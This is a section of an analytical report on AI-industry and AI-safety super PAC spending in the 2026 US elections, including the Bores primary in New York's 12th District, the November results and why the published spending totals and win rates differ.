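On October 4 Politico published an interview with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* (Forster, 2026) covered other remarks from it. According to Stan, Altman also said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He was judging the results, and could have said this without thinking the donations were wrong. His remark still counts against Brockman's reason for giving, because if the aim was to stop the public turning against AI, the spending had instead given critics something new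 to criticise. The remark would apply equally to the money from Anthropic and its staff.

Public First described the withdrawal more bluntly. Its spokesman Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez told the Intercept in late October that "Leading the Future is going dark" and that its biggest backers were "walking away". That was true of the Brockmans, but the network had recently reported $34 million in cash, so it was holding money back rather than running out.

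### Guardrails Alliance and its critics

Guardrails Alliance, founded by Democratic organisers and backed by technology workers, launched in June 2026. It campaigns for workers' rights as well as safety rules for AI companies, so its programme is more clearly left-wing than Public First's. Its super PAC had less than $400,000 in cash at the end of June. By October, the super PAC and its sister 501(c)(4) had together raised $11.7 million.

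The group's best-known donors work for Brockman's company, OpenAI. Fearn (2026) reports in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that seven employees had given more than $215,000 by mid-July, and describes them as researchers responsible for studying AI's risks. Their gifts were politically awkward for OpenAI, but they make up less than 2% of the $11.7 million. Other technology workers may have given much of the rest. The 501(c)(4) doesn't have to disclose its donors, so the group's description of itself is as hard to verify as Public First's claims about its own donors.

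In October Guardrails Alliance spent $1.2 million on its first general-election ads, which opposed three candidates whom Leading the Future supported. They were the Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). The group's executive director, Shaunna Thomas, said that Republican leaders and the Trump administration were "on the other side of the majority of Americans on AI", and urged Democrats to take up the issue "boldly".

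Some Democrats objected to the campaign against members of their own party, warning that it could help elect Republicans who are less inclined to regulate AI. CHC BOLD PAC, which supports Hispanic Democrats, told the group in response that Gomez had been fighting for AI safeguards.

The warning doesn't fit Gomez's own race. His opponent, Angela Gonzales-Torres, was a democratic socialist, so defeating him wouldn't have given the seat to a Republican. The warning makes more sense as an objection to the general strategy, because attacks on Democrats in seats that Republicans could win might hurt the party's chances of gaining a majority, and money spent against Gomez couldn't be used against Republicans. For Guardrails Alliance, the defence of his record also raises the harder question of whether a candidate who supports regulation should lose for accepting the industry's help.

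The group commissioned a poll that suggested the industry's support could hurt candidates. Data for Progress surveyed over 3,000 likely voters in three Midwestern states, and about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew that an AI super PAC had backed that person. Voters often don't know about this backing because so many of the ads leave out AI. The poll is therefore a better guide to how an attack ad might work than to how people would otherwise vote.

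Thomas's test for the November elections was that candidates who took AI money and opposed real regulation had to lose, and that people had to clearly understand this was a central reason for their defeat. Industry groups were already disputing the second part before election day. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that those groups accused AI safety groups of trying to take credit for wins they hadn't caused.

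### Leading the Future's replies

Leading the Future says its critics are going about regulation the wrong way. It told Curi that an AI law would need 60 votes in the Senate, and that anyone serious about safety and AI's benefits "should be focused on building a broad coalition for action". Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, and one party rarely has that many. The network could cite its own support for more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans by mid-October.

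This is a fair point against Guardrails Alliance, whose appeal to Democrats could make AI safety a partisan issue. It is weaker against Public First, which also funds both parties, and it doesn't address the complaint about intimidation. A senator who expects attack ads for supporting a strict bill is less likely to join a coalition behind it, which makes the 60 votes harder to get. Hunt was more direct about the network's purpose in July, when he told Axios that its money would help build "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions".

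The network has also had to defend how it makes payments. Sledge's analysis for the Intercept found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Its Republican arm, American Mission, reported spending $17.4 million since December through one company, Summit Ridge Media Group. Its Democratic arm, Think Big, spent $21.3 million through another, Lantern Production Consultants. Together, these payments made up most of the network's expenses for the year.

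Super PACs have to report whom they pay as well as who funds them. In a complaint filed in May, the Campaign Legal Center alleged that the arrangement breaks FEC rules because the filings list the Delaware companies but not the consultants, pollsters and advertisers behind them. Campaigns often hire a media firm to buy airtime, so a payment to a middleman isn't suspicious in itself. But the wide mix of services billed to each company troubled Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the centre. She suggested that the real vendors might not want their names in FEC reports.

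Public First Action keeps its donors' names private and, if she is right, Leading the Future's arms obscure who ultimately receives their money. Leading the Future had earlier told Wired that its tactics were legal. The FEC hasn't settled the matter because in late October it still lacked the quorum it needs to act on such complaints.

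## The 2026 elections: the Bores primary and the November results

Both networks spent more on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, the Manhattan seat that Democratic congressman Jerry Nadler was leaving, than on any other race of 2026. The fight was over Alex Bores, a state assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Lawmakers weakened the act at Governor Hochul's request, bringing it closer to California's law. CNBC reported that Leading the Future opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for the stricter version.

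### The primary in New York's 12th District

Leading the Future pledged in November 2025 to keep Bores out of Congress. By mid-February it had spent $1.1 million on television ads and messages attacking him, and Public First's Democratic arm had spent $450,000 in response, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Stan puts Leading the Future's final spending at more than $8.1 million and Public First's at about $15 million.

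Leading the Future bought ads attacking Bores, while Public First and its allies bought ads promoting him. Neither side spent heavily to elect any other candidate. Leading the Future therefore had little control over who gained from its attacks, because voters who gave up on Bores had four other candidates to choose from.

Micah Lasher, another assembly member, won the June 23 primary with 39% of the vote. Bores finished a close second, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, was far behind. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety himself. He also supported a moratorium on building data centres, which Bores did not. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

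Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, contributed $10 million in support of Lasher. Together with Leading the Future's $8 million, that roughly equals what all the pro-regulation groups spent on Bores. So Bores didn't have a clear advantage in outside money overall, even though he had more than twice as much AI money behind him as against him. Rogelberg also notes that Lasher was the favourite.

### Why the published totals differ

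Published totals for AI spending on Bores range from $21 million to $27 million. Sledge, who counted only the two main networks, gave the lowest total. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* gave a higher total that included other super PACs that favour strict AI rules.

| Source | Against Bores | For Bores | Total | Whose support for Bores it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
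| Sledge, October | | | $21.3 million | Public First |
| Stan, November | $8.1 million | about $15 million | about $23 million | Public First |
| Politico, June | $8 million | over $18 million | over $26 million | All pro-regulation super PACs |
| Rogelberg, June | $8 million | $19 million | $27 million | All pro-regulation super PACs |

Most of the gap therefore comes from the allied groups. Politico attributed about $12 million of the $18 million to Public First, which leaves about $6 million for the others. Gage names two allies of the network that may account for some of it. You Can Push Back received money from Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the crypto company Ripple, and Dream NYC has donors who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street.

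Estimates of Public First's own share also vary, from about $12 million in the week of the primary to about $15 million in Stan's November article. Subtracting Leading the Future's $8.1 million from Sledge's total gives about $13 million. Late or amended filings could explain the increase, though rounding may account for part of it.

### What each side could claim from the result

Leading the Future had spent money to defeat Bores, but it barely mentioned his loss. Its election-night statement omitted his name and referred to support for "strong and smart guardrails". A person familiar with the group's strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack another candidate on the same scale.

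Carson called the loss "a tactical defeat" for Public First but a "strategic victory" for the AI safety lobby, because it had shown how much money the movement could raise. He also said that pressure from his super PACs had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. The timing is consistent with his claim, since OpenAI's statement and Brockman's message to staff both came in the weeks before the primary. But Brockman was responding to anger among OpenAI employees, and the attacks on Bores could have caused that anger even without pressure from Public First.

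Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thought Carson was making excuses. "You only need to spin when you don't succeed," he told Politico. In his view, Public First had wanted to say it had elected a prominent champion of AI regulation but couldn't.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the pro-regulation group Encode AI, argued that the attacks had backfired. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash carried him to within a few thousand votes of the seat (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Bores did gain a great deal of ground, but his allies were spending more than $18 million on ads for him at the same time. By Eth's reasoning about diminishing returns, those ads should have helped a little-known candidate a great deal. His rise in the polls therefore doesn't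 show how much was due to a backlash and how much to the ads.

The race is also poor evidence that voters want AI regulation, because both leading candidates supported the RAISE Act. It better supports the view that Leading the Future chose its target badly. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it wasn't "crazy to argue" the network should have backed Bores. He suggested that Lasher's support for a data-centre moratorium could do the industry more harm.

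According to Eth, Leading the Future's real audience was other legislators. A legislator who wrote a strict AI bill could now expect wealthy allies to step in, but those allies had outspent the attackers in Bores's race and still lost. Public First also couldn't afford to defend everyone this way. At $12 million to $15 million a race, the $80 million it claimed to have raised by June would have paid for five or six such defences. That should worry legislators only if Leading the Future is willing to mount many more attacks like the one on Bores, and the person who spoke to Politico said it wasn't.

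Bot Mutiny quotes Bores telling the Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", an effect Eth had predicted. Polling by Blue Rose Research, which Rogelberg cites, only partly supports his claim. Among more than 6,000 respondents, AI had risen in importance more than any other issue, but it still ranked 29th out of 39.

### The other primaries

Outside Manhattan, both networks mostly backed winners. CNBC found that by early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries. Two hadn't yet faced voters, and one, Jesse Jackson Jr., had lost. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost.

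Kovacevich said AI super PACs have such records because they usually support incumbents, who nearly always win. The New York primary was also the only race up to then in which the two sides had fought each other.

Two Republican contests in Utah on the same day as the New York primary give a better idea of how voters responded to AI as an issue. Doug Fiefia, a state legislator who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, won his race for the state Senate after campaigning against AI super PACs and technology oligarchs. In a congressional primary, Karianne Lisonbee criticised Representative Blake Moore for declining to oppose a proposed data centre, but Moore won. Axios concluded that challenging the industry wasn't "politically toxic", which Fiefia's win supports. Moore's win suggests that candidates could also decline to challenge the industry and still win, at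 least in a Republican primary in June.

### The results in November

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, reported the next day that at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts had switched parties. One of the Senate seats was in Kansas, where Democrats hadn't won a Senate race since 1932. Within days, the count of House gains had passed 40.

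Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election. It spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Stan reports that super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on her, though Gage found only $3.2 million of this in FEC records. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Before the vote, Rouhandeh (2026) wrote in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* that Graham had received over three times as much from pro-AI groups as any other candidate. Because she wasn't an outstanding champion of AI, he took this as a sign that the industry was desperate to keep its allies.

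The network also backed Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, who both lost. Its Republican arm spent $590,428 on Flint. Another industry-friendly group, Alliance for a Better Future, spent about $2 million on Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan and Iowa, and all three lost.

Public First did well with Democrats and badly with Republicans. These are the candidates Gage names for each network, leaving out Leading the Future's winners in safe seats:

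| | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, Democrats | Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California) | |
| Public First, Republicans | Pete Ricketts (Nebraska) | Carlos De La Cruz (Texas), Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) |
| Leading the Future, Democrats | Jared Moskowitz (Florida) | |
| Leading the Future, Republicans | | Darline Graham (South Carolina), Aaron Flint (Montana), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) |

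All five Democrats in the table won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost, so a candidate's party predicts the result much better than which network backed them. In Florida's 25th District, where the two networks backed opposing candidates, Leading the Future's Democrat, Moskowitz, beat Public First's Republican, Singer. If voters had been choosing between the networks, one would have expected Singer to win.

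Ricketts, the only Republican winner Public First backed, also benefited from much larger spending by Fairshake, the crypto super PAC. Fairshake spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). An ad from Public First in February is unlikely to have made the difference.

The groups that campaigned against candidates saw every one of them lose. Tomorrow Together, a super PAC led by Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris' 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy, opposed six Republicans. Guardrails Alliance opposed five candidates. Gage counts this as 11 for 11, but both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the total is ten candidates. Nine of them were Republicans, in a terrible year for the party.

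The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. His opponent wasn't a Republican, so the national swing can't explain his defeat. Of the ten losses, his is the best evidence that attacking a candidate over AI money can work, although it is only one race and his opponent may have had other advantages.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", in a statement that Stan quotes. That is close to the truth for Leading the Future, which lost its biggest bet and now faces a Congress run by the party more sceptical of its industry. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely as a result. But Public First didn't cause most of this, and most of the Republicans it backed lost on the same night, which hurt the group because its plan depends on having allies in both parties.

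Leading the Future had more than $20 million left and answered its critics by looking ahead, saying that "2028 will show who actually cares."

### How a win rate can mislead

Publishing a win rate is the usual way to make a super PAC look powerful. After the election, Fairshake told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White separated those races by how competitive they were. Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the clear or likely favourite, and 10 of 18 competitive races, or 56%. Small gifts to candidates who were certain to win had raised the overall rate, and about half the money had gone to losers.

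*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) also divided spending between winning and losing sides, but for crypto and AI super PACs combined. They had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the vote, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. These totals are a poor measure of how AI groups alone performed, because the crypto industry spent $64 million on one Ohio Senate race.

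Leading the Future's record looks weaker by the same test. Its candidates won 25 of the 26 primaries decided by July (96%). In the general election, they lost all three races that Gage classes as competitive, and all the winners except Moskowitz were in safe seats. The group's most expensive success was the defeat of Bores, but the nominee who beat him had co-sponsored the same law.

Public First won 10 of its 11 primaries (91%), but its one loss, the Bores race, was by far its most expensive. If it spent $12 million to $15 million on Bores, that was 60% to 75% of the $20 million that CNBC had counted by the end of June. The four Democrats in the table that Public First backed won in November, but the swing to their party would have helped them even without its support.

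This sorting depends on which races count as competitive, and that can change during a campaign. Stan describes Leading the Future's $10 million as going mostly to safe seats, but more than half of it went to Graham and Flint alone. Stan could still be right that most of the races were for safe seats. Sledge, using independent race ratings, found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. That would be about $3 million, less than the $4.5 million that Rouhandeh reported for Graham at about the same time. Sledge's ratings probably didn't treat South Carolina as contested, in which case the network may have thought it was backing another likely winner.

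### The Democratic wave and the data centres

The swing to the Democrats hurt Leading the Future partly because it and its allies had spent more on Republicans. Shortly before the election, Rouhandeh counted $18.5 million in spending by pro-AI groups on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. A network with the same policies and more Democratic candidates would have done better. Gage's guide credits the pro-regulation groups with perfect records, but Gage warns that the effect of their money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

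Anger over data centres is the best reason to think that AI contributed to the wave. Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and sided against the industry on 40. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran ads against technology companies or data centres, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). The parties had also diverged on the subject. On a Newsweek scale from one (sceptic) to five (booster), Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97. Chow (2026) concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that voters' anger about data centres helped Democrats to win.

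The ballot measures are strong evidence of voters' views on data centres, because people were voting on exactly that question. They are much weaker evidence of voters' views on Public First's priorities. Someone can vote against a data centre because of its demand for water and electricity and have no opinion on safety testing or chip exports. The measures were also local, and people in a town about to get a data centre have more reason to care than most of the country does.

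The evidence is weaker still for congressional races. In an exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, but they could call many issues major, and larger shares named government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. The figure is not directly comparable with the issue's recent ranking of 29th in another poll, which used a different question.

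The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from AI, cited the 56% in its newsletter but cautioned that AI's effect on the congressional results was unclear (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*). The center welcomed the results as a success for supporters of regulation, so it had no obvious reason to play down AI's part in them. Hashim went a little further, writing that AI didn't seem to have decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

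A better test would compare candidates with others from the same party in similar districts. If Democrats backed by Public First gained more ground than other Democrats, or Republicans backed by Leading the Future lost more than other Republicans, the difference could reflect AI money or a reaction against it. But super PACs choose whom to support, and they may have picked candidates who were already doing unusually well or badly.
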